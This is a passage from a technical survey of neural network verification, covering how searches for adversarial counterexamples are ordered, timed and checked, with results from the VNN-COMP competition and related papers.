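For the toy classifier, the margin satisfies the linear bound m(x1, x2) ≥ 0.38 − x1 + 0.5·x2 over the whole box. An adversarial input has a negative margin, so the right-hand side must be negative, which means x1 > 0.38 + 0.5·x2. Since x2 is at least −1, x1 must be above −0.12. The search can therefore discard the part of the box where x1 ≤ −0.12, which is 44% of the box.

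Recalculating the bound on the remaining region gives x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.32, which is negative only if x1 is below 0.82 and x2 is below 0.88. After two rounds, 44% of the original box remains, and the search has not yet split it.

Koller and colleagues do this with zonotopes and run eight rounds on each new sub-box. They compared their verifier with and without trimming:

| Problems | Counterexamples without trimming | Counterexamples with trimming | Proofs without trimming | Proofs with trimming |
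|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 47 | 47 | 138 | 138 |
| safeNLP | 575 | 652 | 298 | 311 |
| CORA image classifiers | 54 | 128 | 18 | 18 |

Trimming more than doubled the number of counterexamples for the image classifiers. In each sub-box the verifier tests a point suggested by the failed proof, and trimming concentrates these points where the margin could still be negative. But trimming takes time. On a set of networks with only two inputs, it hardly reduced the number of subproblems, and the average time rose from 18.7 to 36.1 seconds. Like step 3 of the loop, trimming depends on correct bounds.

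### Learning where to cut

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) presents Charon, a tool that learns its splitting rule from examples. Charon runs PGD on each sub-box first. If PGD finds no adversarial input, a learned policy chooses how precise a proof to attempt. It can use intervals, which are fast but loose, or zonotopes, which are slower but tighter, and it can also divide the set of possible values into several zonotopes. If the proof fails, the policy decides where to split the sub-box.

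The policy uses only four numbers: the distance from the centre to the lowest-margin point that PGD found, the margin at that point, the size of the gradient there, and the average side length. It chooses whether to split the longest side or the most influential feature, and places the cut between the centre and the lowest-margin point. For example, if a side runs from −1 to 1 and the lowest-margin point is at 0.5, a learned value of 0.4 puts the cut at 0.2.

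Anderson and colleagues trained the policy on just 12 properties of an aircraft network. They used Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose each new setting to try. Each solved property was scored by the time it took, and each one still unsolved after 700 seconds was scored as 1,400 seconds, with lower scores being better. They then applied the policy to image classifiers without retraining it.

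Even with a good policy, the basic loop might never end. Suppose the lowest margin in a box is exactly zero, at a single point. The bounds may never become positive around that point, and the search may get close to it without ever reaching it. Charon avoids this by stopping as soon as it finds a margin of at most δ, a small positive number that the user chooses. It therefore always ends with either a proof that the box is safe or an input whose margin is at most δ, a guarantee called delta-completeness.

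The argument takes three steps:

1. Every cut shrinks the sub-box by at least some fixed factor.
2. The gap between the upper and lower bounds on the margin shrinks in proportion to the sub-box, so after enough cuts it is less than δ.
3. If the lower bound is then positive, the sub-box is safe. If not, the upper bound is below δ, so every input in the sub-box has a margin below δ and the search can return any of them.

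However, the returned input may not be adversarial. With δ = 0.01, a search that tested box centres on the toy classifier would stop after the fourth cut, at (0.25, −0.25). The classifier labels this point correctly, with a margin of 0.005. A real counterexample is nearby in this case, but the same result could be a false alarm if the whole box were safe. A smaller δ makes false alarms rarer but can require more cuts.

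Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on 602 problems about seven image classifiers, in which bright pixels could become brighter and all others stayed fixed. ReluVal and Reluplex, two earlier complete verifiers, could also handle 585 of these problems. On those, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex, with a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time each. Charon found 123 counterexamples, while ReluVal found none and Reluplex found one.

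The counterexamples are good evidence for running a gradient search inside the loop, which ReluVal did not do. The evidence for learning the policy is weaker. ReluVal proved only 35% to 70% of the boxes that Charon proved safe, but the two tools also compute their bounds differently. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose the comparison because Charon's software did not support ReluVal's type of bound. A fairer test would compare Charon using the learned policy with Charon using a fixed rule, such as always halving the longest side.

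### Which part to open first

A good search order can end the search much sooner if a box is unsafe, but it makes little difference if the box is safe, because the search has to deal with every part eventually. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, point out that the standard method takes parts in the order they were created. Their tool, Oliva, first examines the parts most likely to contain a counterexample.

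Oliva splits on ReLU units, not on features, so its parts are not generally boxes. But its ordering needs only a bound and a depth for each part, so a search over sub-boxes could use it too. The score is

λ × (depth / number of ReLU units) + (1 − λ) × (bound / lowest bound),

where depth is the number of splits that led to the part, and λ, normally 0.5, sets the balance between the two terms. A lower bound suggests that the margin may go further below zero. Greater depth means that the verifier has had to approximate less, so a bound that is still negative is more likely to reflect a real counterexample.

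In practice the bound matters much more than the depth. One of the test networks has 3,172 units, so a part 20 splits deep gets only about 0.003 from the first term, while the second can contribute up to 0.5.

Oliva has two versions. The greedy one follows the higher score at every fork. The other borrows from simulated annealing, an optimization method that makes many random choices early on and fewer later. At each fork it chooses at random with probability

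exp(−(difference between the scores) / T),

and otherwise follows the higher score. T starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round. If the scores differ by 0.3, the chance of taking the less promising branch is about 37% at the start and about 2.5% after 230 rounds.

Zhang and colleagues ran both versions on 690 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The baseline in the table uses the same bounds and rule for choosing units as Oliva, but opens parts in the order they were created.

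| Network | Problems | Baseline | alpha-beta-CROWN | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 131 | 112 |

In total, the greedy version solved 539 problems and the baseline solved 276. Since the two differ mainly in their order, this is strong evidence that order matters on the CIFAR-10 networks. Order made little difference on MNIST. As expected, the gains came from unsafe boxes, and Oliva took about as long as the baseline on safe ones.

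The greedy version's median speed-up was 2.2, and its best was 81. In the worst case Oliva ran at a fiftieth of the baseline's speed, so a bad order can also slow the search. The annealing version partly fixes this, because a second run with different random choices explores the parts in a different order. In a single run it solved 11 problems that the greedy version missed, but missed 40 that the greedy version solved.

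A low bound can also mislead, because it may just be loose. A search that opens the lowest bound first would open the safe example from Bunel and colleagues before the unsafe toy classifier. This order is more reliable when all the bounds are about equally loose, which is more likely for sub-boxes of similar size from the same network. When some bounds are much looser than others, the lowest margin the search has found in each sub-box is a useful second guide. After the fourth cut on the toy classifier, the margins at the two centres were 0.205 and 0.005, and the smaller one also pointed to the half where the fifth cut found the counterexample.

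## Counting the cost and setting time limits

To judge whether a search is practical, a user has to estimate how many seconds it will take to process its vertices, gradient steps or sub-boxes. This estimate depends mostly on the time for one run of the classifier, and it helps the user decide which search to try first and when to stop.

### From runs to seconds

For example, the competition's safeNLP queries have 30 features and a limit of 20 seconds. Their two networks each have 128 hidden units and two outputs, so one run takes 30 × 128 + 128 × 2 = 4,096 multiplications. At an assumed rate of a million runs per second, a computer would do about 4.1 billion multiplications per second, which is realistic for a current processor.

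A gradient step takes about as long as three runs of the network, one to compute the scores and roughly two for the backward pass. In a splitting search, each sub-box also takes about three runs, one to test its centre and two for an interval bound.

| Search | Equivalent runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every vertex, all 30 features | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes |
| Every vertex over 25 features, 5 fixed | 33.6 million | 34 s |
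| Every vertex over 24 features, 6 fixed | 16.8 million | 17 s |
| PGD, 1,000 starts of 100 steps | 300,000 | 0.3 s |
| Splitting, all sub-boxes down to 21 cuts | 12.6 million | 13 s |
| Splitting, every side halved once (30 cuts) | 6.4 billion | 1.8 hours |

The PGD row uses the alpha-beta-CROWN team's budget for filtering the competition's vision transformer queries. The splitting rows show the worst case, in which the bounds never prove a sub-box safe.

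Twenty seconds is enough to check every vertex over 24 features, but with the other six features fixed, the search covers only 1 in 64 of all the vertices. PGD takes a third of a second to run its 1,000 starts, so it could run about 66,000 in the full 20 seconds.

The competition results also favour PGD here. According to Ladner and colleagues, the two best verifiers settled all 1,080 safeNLP queries and found 662 of the boxes unsafe. SuperSimple, the PGD baseline, found a counterexample in all 662. SobolBox, which samples points and improves the best ones without using the network's gradients, found counterexamples in 203. A user with 20 seconds should therefore start with PGD and try vertices only if it fails.

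The same budget takes far longer to run on a large network. VGGNet-16, an image classifier in the competition, has 138 million weights. One run uses each weight at least once, so the computer above could do at most 30 runs per second, and the 1,000 PGD starts would take nearly three hours. The time limit for the 18 queries about this network averaged 20 minutes, enough for at most 120 starts. A graphics processor would speed up both networks, but VGGNet-16 would still need at least 34,000 times as much work per run as the smaller one.

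Verifiers also take time to start. Ladner and colleagues measured 0.9 seconds for nnenum, 5.6 for alpha-beta-CROWN and 10.9 for ACT, and adjusted the time limits to compensate. Outside a competition, nobody makes this adjustment. Starting alpha-beta-CROWN separately for each of the 1,080 safeNLP queries would take about 1.7 hours on startup alone. It is better to load the network once and run all the queries in one session, if the tool allows it.

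### Quick finds and slow failures

A gradient search usually succeeds quickly or not at all. In *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) timed PGD on 600 queries about systems that compress an image into a few numbers, send them by radio, and classify the image that the receiver reconstructs. The queries let the image blur and the radio channel noise vary.

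PGD either found a counterexample almost at once or ran for the full 60 seconds. It succeeded on 291 queries, so the other 309 took 18,540 seconds, or more than five hours, without finding a counterexample. The verifiers proved 263 of the boxes safe, so no search could have succeeded on those.

PGD can't show that a box is safe, so its median time was about 60 seconds, compared with about 10 and 12 seconds for the two verifiers. With a 5-second limit, its failed searches would have taken 26 minutes instead of five hours, and it would probably have found nearly all the same counterexamples.

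Manino and colleagues ran eight verifiers for ordinary C code on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, their set of 912 C programs containing neural network code. They knew the right answer to each query and set a time limit of 900 seconds. Almost all the wrong answers came in the first few seconds, while the correct ones were spread fairly evenly over the 900. The tools gave 793 correct answers and 225 wrong ones, so about 22% of their definite answers were wrong.

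Many of the fast wrong answers seem to come from missing information about mathematical functions. CBMC, the tool with the most wrong answers, often treats a function such as the exponential as if it could return any number, which makes it easy to find violations that may not be real. When Manino and colleagues supplied code for these functions, CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25, while its correct answers fell only from 371 to 354.

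A fast "unsafe" from a verifier is therefore worth checking. The correct answers were also spread evenly over time, so a much shorter limit would have missed many of them. But these tools analyze every rounding step in C code, so their times are a poor indication of how long verifiers built for neural networks would take.

More than half of the runs without an answer ended close to the 900-second limit. Almost a third ended in the first few seconds, often because the tool did not support something in the program, which extra time would not fix.

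### Searching before or during the proof

Since a successful search is usually fast, most tools search first and try to prove safety only if the search fails. SuperSimple works this way. So does Vanderbilt University's NNV, which tests a fixed number of sampled inputs, then computes rough bounds, then tighter ones, and finally attempts an exact analysis. Agate instead runs its attack and proof at the same time, usually on the same graphics processor.

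To compare these orders, suppose that proving that a box is safe takes 10 seconds, and that a search finds an easy counterexample in 0.1 seconds and a hard one in 5 seconds.

| Order | Safe box | Easy counterexample | Hard counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for up to 60 s, then prove | 70 s | 0.1 s | 5 s |
| Search for up to 1 s, then prove | 11 s | 0.1 s | 1 s, plus the verifier's time |
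| Both at once, at half speed each | 20 s | 0.2 s | 10 s |

A short search followed by a proof attempt is the best choice for most boxes. But if a counterexample is hard to find, the search may miss it, and the verifier may then run until the time limit without finding it either. Running the search and the proof attempt at the same time avoids this risk. This takes at most twice as long as the faster method alone, and the user doesn't need to know in advance which is faster.

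A third option is to alternate between search and verification, as alpha-beta-CROWN does when it repeats its search inside sub-boxes. The first search can then be short, because later searches may still find the counterexamples it misses.

The competition allows one rough comparison between the first and third rows of the table. On safeNLP, SuperSimple found 662 counterexamples and 161 proofs, while Agate found 162 proofs and received 661 penalties. A late bug corrupted the counterexamples Agate wrote, so most of those penalties were probably for counterexamples it had really found. If so, the order made almost no difference on these small networks, where both methods had plenty of time.

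The type of search matters more on large inputs. On safeNLP, NNV found 645 of the 662 counterexamples (97%). On 200 queries about CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it found 12 and SuperSimple found 33. Sampling may work well with 30 features, as in safeNLP, but it rarely succeeds with the 3,072 in a CIFAR-100 image, so a short first search on images should use gradients.

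### Trying the likeliest wrong class first

With ten classes, a query splits into nine smaller ones, one for each wrong class, and a counterexample in any of them answers the whole query. In *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Wan and colleagues therefore start with the wrong class most likely to be predicted somewhere in the box, a method they call eager falsification.

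Guo and colleagues choose which class to target by ranking the classes using lower bounds on the correct class's lead over the whole box. They found that the class with the second-highest score at the original input is not always the right target. For example, suppose that the correct class leads class B by 0.2 and class C by 0.5 at the centre of the box, but the lower bound on its lead over the whole box is 0.1 for B and −0.4 for C. Although B is closer at the centre, the bounds show that no input in the box can be classified as B, so only C remains to be searched.

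Adding the method to four existing verifiers gave reported speed-ups of up to 218 times. If each of the nine smaller queries takes equally long and only one contains a counterexample, a random order reaches it after five queries on average and a perfect order after one. Ordering alone would then give an average speed-up of five, and only nine compared with the worst order. For the 43 classes of German traffic signs, the average would be 21.5.

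A speed-up of 218 must therefore also have another cause, unless the network had hundreds of classes. Some classes may take far longer than others, so a good order avoids the slowest ones. The original verifiers may also have had to handle all the classes in one large problem. The figure of 218 is the best case rather than a typical speed-up. Like the order of sub-boxes, the order of classes saves no time on a safe box.

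The method also needs a rule for classes it can't decide. If an incomplete verifier returns "unknown" for one class, Guo and colleagues set a marker and move on to the next. A counterexample for a later class still settles the query. But if the verifier proves all the other classes harmless, the marker makes the final result "unknown" instead of "safe". Without such a marker, a verifier can go wrong like the one in which Troxell and colleagues found a bug, which reported only the result of its last check.

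Setting a time limit also means choosing how to divide it among the classes. Splitting 20 seconds equally among nine classes gives each about 2.2 seconds. When the aim is to find a counterexample, it makes sense to give more time to the class most likely to yield one. An equal split suits a proof better, because a single undecided class prevents the proof.

### Limits that grow with each cut

A splitting search needs a time limit for each sub-box as well as one for the whole query. If the sub-box limit is too short, the search keeps splitting sub-boxes that it could have settled with a little more time. If it is too long, a few difficult sub-boxes use up all the time for the query.

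*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts with a short time limit and raises it. The program gives the verifier Marabou 5 seconds for the whole box. If Marabou times out, the program halves the box across its longest side and gives each half 7.5 seconds. Every further cut multiplies the limit by 1.5, and the program stops after 1,200 seconds in total.

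In the worst case, every attempt times out. Each level then has twice as many sub-boxes as the one before, and each sub-box has 1.5 times as long, so the time per level triples:

| Cuts | Sub-boxes | Limit for each | Time for this level | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| 1 | 2 | 7.5 s | 15 s | 20 s |
| 2 | 4 | 11.3 s | 45 s | 65 s |
| 3 | 8 | 16.9 s | 135 s | 200 s |
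| 4 | 16 | 25.3 s | 405 s | 605 s |
| 5 | 32 | 38.0 s | 1,215 s | 1,820 s |

If it runs attempts one after another, the program can finish the level with 16 sub-boxes but not the one with 32. With a constant limit of 5 seconds per attempt, it would finish the level with 64 after 635 seconds. But if each sub-box needed 6 seconds, every attempt would time out without a result.

The order of the attempts also matters. The totals assume that the program finishes each level before it starts the next. If it always continues with one half of the sub-box it has just cut, it may spend the whole 1,200 seconds in one corner of the box and miss an adversarial input anywhere else. Eleven attempts in a row take 855 seconds, and the last covers only 1/1,024 of the box.

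Elsaleh and colleagues tested the schedule on 680 queries about a spacecraft docking system with four state variables. Marabou solved 189 of them without any cuts, and they used the remaining 491 for the comparison. The plain version solved 489 of these in an average of 84.1 seconds, far below the 1,200-second limit, so most queries probably needed only a few cuts.

Their main contribution is a way to reuse work from attempts that timed out. Marabou splits on whether ReLU units are active or inactive, and it may prove that some combination of these states, called a conflict, cannot lead to a counterexample. A conflict that holds in the whole box also holds in each half, so the program passes it on to the halves and Marabou does not have to prove it again. This version solved all 491 queries and cut the average time to 43.9 seconds.

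The result makes a short first time limit more attractive, because a timeout no longer discards everything the verifier has learned. If a "safe" verdict is suspected to be wrong, however, each new attempt should start without the conflicts from earlier attempts.

### Stopping before the limit

A search that is going to fail should stop as early as possible. VeriNet ends its gradient search when progress becomes too slow. Plain PGD with restarts has no such rule, so it used the full 60 seconds on every safe box in Le and colleagues' experiments. A simple remedy is to stop after a fixed number of starts that don't improve the lowest margin.

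In a splitting search, the number of undecided sub-boxes is a clearer sign of whether the search will finish. Each cut replaces one sub-box with two, which adds one to the list, and each proof removes one. The list therefore shrinks only while the verifier proves more than half of the sub-boxes it examines. If the list is still growing halfway to the time limit, the search is unlikely to finish unless the bounds improve sharply.

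A growing list of unresolved sub-boxes is a reason to stop trying to prove safety, but not necessarily to stop searching for a counterexample. Bounds improve as sub-boxes get smaller, so the list can start to shrink late in the run. If the box is unsafe, a counterexample may turn up at any time, however long the list is.

Varying the time limit between queries also helps when there are many of them. Competition limits mostly reflect a shared budget of six hours per benchmark, so the 1,080 safeNLP queries get 20 seconds each and the 186 aircraft queries get 116 seconds each. When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, the times ranged from seconds to days, so no single limit would suit them all well.

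A better plan is to run a short first pass over all the queries and save the remaining time for those it leaves undecided. On safeNLP, SuperSimple settled 823 of the 1,080 queries without any splitting. At one second per query, such a pass would take 18 minutes. The rest of the six hours would give each of the 257 remaining queries about 80 seconds instead of 20. All 257 boxes are safe, so the extra time should go to the verifier rather than to more searching.

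### How the limit changes the results

A timeout gives no answer, so the correct result to record is "unknown", even if one answer seems more likely. The competition's scoring encourages this by giving 0 points for "unknown", 10 for a right answer and −150 for a wrong one, so a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right.

SobolBox calls a box safe if none of the outputs it has found is a violation, although its search may have missed the worst input. On 21 queries about image generators, it gave 19 right answers and received two penalties, for a total of −110 points. It would have scored higher by answering "unknown" every time.

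Some programs need a definite answer to continue. Elsaleh and colleagues also used Marabou to look for a small set of features that guarantees a classifier's answer, even if all the other features change freely. When Marabou timed out on a group of features, the program kept them in the set, just as it would after a counterexample. This is safe, because a set with too many features still guarantees the answer. But it is only a way of handling an "unknown" result, so the record should not list the timeout as a counterexample.

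The choice of limit can change the results as much as the choice of verifier. When Konstantin Kaulen selected 60 hard image queries for the competition, he sorted them by how long alpha-beta-CROWN had taken:

| Time limit | Queries settled | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 12 | 20% |
| 100 s | 24 | 40% |
| 1,000 s | 42 | 70% |

The verifier, networks and boxes are the same in every row. Kaulen chose how many queries to take from each range of times, so the percentages do not describe image queries in general. But a paper that used only these queries could report a success rate of 20% or 70%, depending on its time limit.

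Timeouts can also make one network look less safe than another. Le and colleagues compared systems that send 16, 32 or 64 numbers per image, with 300 queries for each. These are the results with NeuralSAT:

| Numbers sent | Proved safe | Counterexamples | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| 32 | 13 | 95 | 192 |
| 64 | 1 | 94 | 205 |

In the table, NeuralSAT found slightly fewer counterexamples for systems sending 64 numbers than for those sending 16, and PGD's count also fell, from 106 to 91. The main difference was in the number of timeouts. These results do not support Le and colleagues' conclusion that the systems sending 64 numbers are more vulnerable.

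Each timed-out box could be safe or unsafe, so the true share of safe boxes is between 50% and 65% for the system with 16 numbers, and between 0.3% and 69% for the one with 64. The larger system could therefore be safer. But the experiment shows that the smaller system is much easier to certify, which is a good reason to prefer it when a proof is required.

A useful record includes the time limit, the hardware and the reason for every missing answer. The tool's label may not be enough, since CBMC reports a timeout as an error. The record should also make clear whether the limit applies to processor time or elapsed time. Manino and colleagues allowed 900 seconds of processor time on four cores, which runs out after 225 seconds of elapsed time if all four cores are busy.

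## Confirming that an input found is a real counterexample

A successful search returns a candidate that its own copy of the network misclassifies. Before calling the box unsafe, the user should check that the candidate lies in the box, that the deployed network also misclassifies it, that it is still misclassified after being rounded and stored, and that it could occur in practice. These checks take far less time than the search.

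### The input must lie in the box exactly

Computers can't store most decimal fractions exactly. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so a search that moves a feature to an upper limit of 0.1 may end up just outside the box. Vertex searches and PGD often run into this because they put many features exactly at their limits. The fix is to use the next 32-bit number inside the box, here about 0.099999994, and run the classifier again. Saving the input can cause the same problem, since a 32-bit number may need to be written with nine significant digits to be read back exactly.

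It is tempting to ignore such tiny errors, but a tolerance on the limits changes the question. Suppose a feature x runs from 0 to 1 and the margin is

m(x) = 1.00005 − x.

The lowest margin in the box is 0.00005, at x = 1, so the box is safe. If the checker lets inputs exceed the box's limits by 0.0001, it also accepts x = 1.0001, where the margin is −0.00005. One tool can then correctly prove the box safe while the checker accepts another tool's counterexample, because that counterexample lies just outside the original box.

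### The deployed network must get it wrong

The same network can give slightly different scores on different machines. Most competition networks come as ONNX files, and Manino and colleagues point out that this standard format does not fix the order of arithmetic operations. The order matters because computers round after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

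In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small image classifier on a Raspberry Pi using two implementations of its operations. The 32-bit scores differed between the two on all 1,000 test images, but the predicted class never changed. An 8-bit version of the network gave identical scores with both. But the 8-bit version is a different classifier from the 32-bit original, so a counterexample to one needs to be tested again on the other.

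These were ordinary test images, and adversarial inputs can lie much closer to the point where the answer changes. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) reports a retest of 25,820 altered inputs that had changed a speech classifier's answer. All of them gave the same class as before on a graphics processor, and 99.9% did on an ordinary processor, where 25 went back to the class of the unaltered input.

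Manino and colleagues also lost some counterexamples when they translated competition networks into C code. They had to drop two of the 208 queries with known counterexamples because none of the eleven counterexamples for those two worked on the C version.

A search can guard against rounding error by continuing for a few steps after the margin turns negative. On the two-feature classifier, PGD with steps of 0.2 stops at (0.4, −0.4), where the margin is −0.02. At (0.35, −0.3) the margin is −0.12, so a rounding error would have to be six times as large to change its sign.

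### How the competition treats borderline cases

The competition's organisers ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples held on one machine but not on another. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10^−6. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the entrants that only fifth and sixth place changed hands, but the numbers of penalties changed much more:

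| Tool | Penalties, no tolerance | Penalties, tolerance | Correct "safe" answers, no tolerance | Correct "safe" answers, tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |

For every tool, the rise in penalties equals the fall in correct "safe" answers. The tolerance thus appears to have caused 433 "safe" answers to be counted as errors, although some may be correct for the original query.

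For 2026, Ladner and colleagues removed the tolerance on inputs. They ran each submitted input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, on an ordinary processor. The scores from this reference run then decided the result:

| Input | Reference run | Points | Refutes another tool's "safe"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the box | Violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes |
| In the box | Violates it only if outputs may be off by 10^−4 | 10 | No |
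| In the box | No violation even then | −150 | No |
| Outside the box | Any | −150 | No |

The second row protects tools whose counterexamples are valid in exact arithmetic but fail narrowly in the reference run. It also allows two contradictory answers to both earn full points. In the example above, x = 1 lies in the box and has a margin of 0.00005, so a tool that submits it gets 10 points, as does a tool that proves the box safe.

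Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a compromise. The reference run also rounds, so its scores can differ from the exact scores that many verifiers analyze. Fixing the software makes the result repeatable within the competition, but a different implementation could still give a different result for a borderline input. The processor can also vary, because each input runs on the type of machine its team chose.

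Outside the competition, users should check counterexamples on the deployed system instead of the reference run. A user who finds only a borderline counterexample should record its margin and the software used, and keep searching for a clearer one.

### Agate's invalid counterexamples

A mistake made after the search can badly hurt a verifier's score. In Agate, an early-stage verifier by David Shriver, a late bug in the code that prepared counterexamples for submission corrupted them. Agate received 955 penalties and no credit for any counterexample, and it finished last with a score of 0 despite 254 correct proofs.

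Ladner and colleagues don't say what the bug was, but an example shows how such a step can go wrong. Agate rewrites queries much as DNNF does, so that the attack can work in a box where every feature runs from 0 to 1. The tool must then convert the result back to the original limits. For the two-feature classifier, the adversarial input (0.35, −0.3) becomes (0.675, 0.35) in the rescaled box. If a tool skipped the conversion back, it would submit (0.675, 0.35), which is inside the original box but has a margin of 0.53.

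A tool can catch such errors by reading back the file it wrote and running the input in it through the original network. If the check fails, the tool should return "unknown". Shriver has since fixed the bug and extended Agate's tests to catch similar ones.

Seven other tools received penalties in the main track:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
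| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 |

These numbers combine wrong "safe" verdicts with invalid or missing counterexamples, so they are not a ranking of soundness. A wrong "safe" verdict could lead someone to deploy an unsafe classifier, while a missing counterexample may only mean that the tool found a valid one but failed to save it.

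### The input must survive rounding and storage

Searches for adversarial images usually treat pixel values as continuous, but most image files store them as whole numbers, and rounding an adversarial image to fit can undo the attack. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DMS* that JPEG, PNG and BMP files store whole numbers, while TIFF and OpenEXR can also store fractions.

Suppose the two-feature classifier's inputs can only be multiples of 0.2. The point (0.28, −0.32) has a margin of −0.04, but rounding it to the nearest allowed values gives (0.2, −0.4), where the margin is 0.08. One of Zhu and colleagues' methods instead rounds each value in the direction the gradient favours. Here the margin falls as either feature rises, so the method rounds both up to (0.4, −0.2), where the margin is −0.02.

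Gradient rounding can also fail, because the gradient may change between the original point and the rounded one. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats the choice of rounding directions as a separate search problem. If each of n pixel values can be rounded up or down, there are 2^n possible results.

Sometimes none of the misclassified points in the box is an allowed input. This happens if the two features can only be multiples of 0.25. The box is then unsafe as a mathematical region, even though the classifier is right on every input the system can receive.

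Rounding can also move an input out of the box. If a pixel has the value 100 and may change by 1% of the 255-step range, its upper limit is 102.55. If a search reaches this limit, rounding to 103 puts the pixel above it. The user should therefore repeat the first two checks on the rounded input.

The last test should start from the saved file, because different software can read the same image differently. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) reports that two phone brands gave different predictions from three others on the same photographs. The differences disappeared with PNG files, so the researchers suspected the phones' JPEG decoding. PNG is safer for storing a counterexample because it keeps whole-number pixel values unchanged. But if the deployed system receives JPEGs, the input must also remain a counterexample after JPEG compression.

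### The input must be possible

A box allows every combination of feature values, including combinations that can't occur. In a loan application, for example, the number of open accounts must be a whole number and can't exceed the total number of accounts. A proof for the whole box still covers every input that can occur, since the box contains them all. But a counterexample that can't occur doesn't show whether any input that can occur is adversarial.

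Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), present two attacks for such tabular data. They handle four kinds of constraint: features that can't change, upper and lower limits, data types, and relations between features. In one of their datasets, a loan must run for 36 or 60 months and the accounts must obey the rule above. The attack turns these conditions into a penalty:

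min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts).

A 40-month loan with 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6. A possible input has a penalty of 0.

The first attack, CAPGD, is a form of PGD that tries to raise the classifier's loss and lower the penalty at the same time. It runs once from the original input and once from a random point, and halves its step size when progress stalls. Small steps rarely make two quantities exactly equal, so after each step a repair operation sets any feature defined by an equation to the required value. It also enforces limits and data types, but does not guarantee that the other relations hold, so the final input still needs checking.

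CAPGD is fast but often fails when there are many constraints. The second attack, CAA, therefore runs CAPGD first and then tries MOEVA, a slower evolutionary search, on the inputs where CAPGD failed.

Simonetto and colleagues tested the attacks on four datasets and five types of network. The table shows the results for one type, TabNet. Accuracy is the percentage of attacked inputs that the network still classified correctly, counting impossible inputs as failed attacks.

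| Dataset | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Time, MOEVA | Time, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links | 93.4% | 19.3% | 17.5% | 11.0% | 165 s | 58 s |
| Loans | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 68 s | 23 s |
| Botnet traffic | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 157 s | 182 s |
| Intensive care | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 77 s | 25 s |

CAA lowered accuracy the most, or tied for the most, in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network, and it was up to five times as fast as MOEVA. CAPGD found valid adversarial inputs for 6,597 original inputs on which two earlier gradient attacks had both failed.

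On the botnet data, which has 360 constraints, CAPGD fooled none of the five networks, but MOEVA fooled three. A failed gradient search is therefore weak evidence of safety when there are this many constraints.

The constraints can also go into the verifier's query. VNN-LIB 2.0 supports linear relations, so the query can exclude inputs with more open accounts than total accounts.

### The new class must be wrong

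The classifier may not be wrong about a candidate counterexample if the search has changed what the input shows. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, gives the example of a handwritten 0 that also looks like a 6. If the network changes its answer from 0 to 6, a person may find either answer reasonable.

In one study, researchers checked alpha-beta-CROWN's counterexamples by eye for one network per dataset. They counted the new class as acceptable in 79 of 695 cases on MNIST (11.4%, although their text gives 12.86%) and in 35 of 615 on CIFAR-10 (5.7%).

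To avoid such cases, Afzal and colleagues had nine other classifiers label each original MNIST image. They accepted every class that at least three of these classifiers chose, and had the verifier search only for inputs that the network put in some other class. On the same MNIST network, this left 682 counterexamples, and the network's answer was still acceptable for 22 of them (3.2%). Nearly all the boxes still had a counterexample, but far fewer of the counterexamples were debatable.

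## Judging a search by what it finds and what it misses

A search settles a query if it finds a confirmed counterexample, but leaves the query open if it finds nothing. The less often the search misses adversarial inputs that exist, the more a failure to find one should reassure the user.

### How much a simple search finds

In the main track of the 2026 competition, the PGD baseline SuperSimple came fairly close to the winner's number of counterexamples. It found 1,007, slightly more than the 998 found by NeuralSAT, a far more sophisticated verifier. SobolBox, which doesn't use the network's internals, found far fewer.

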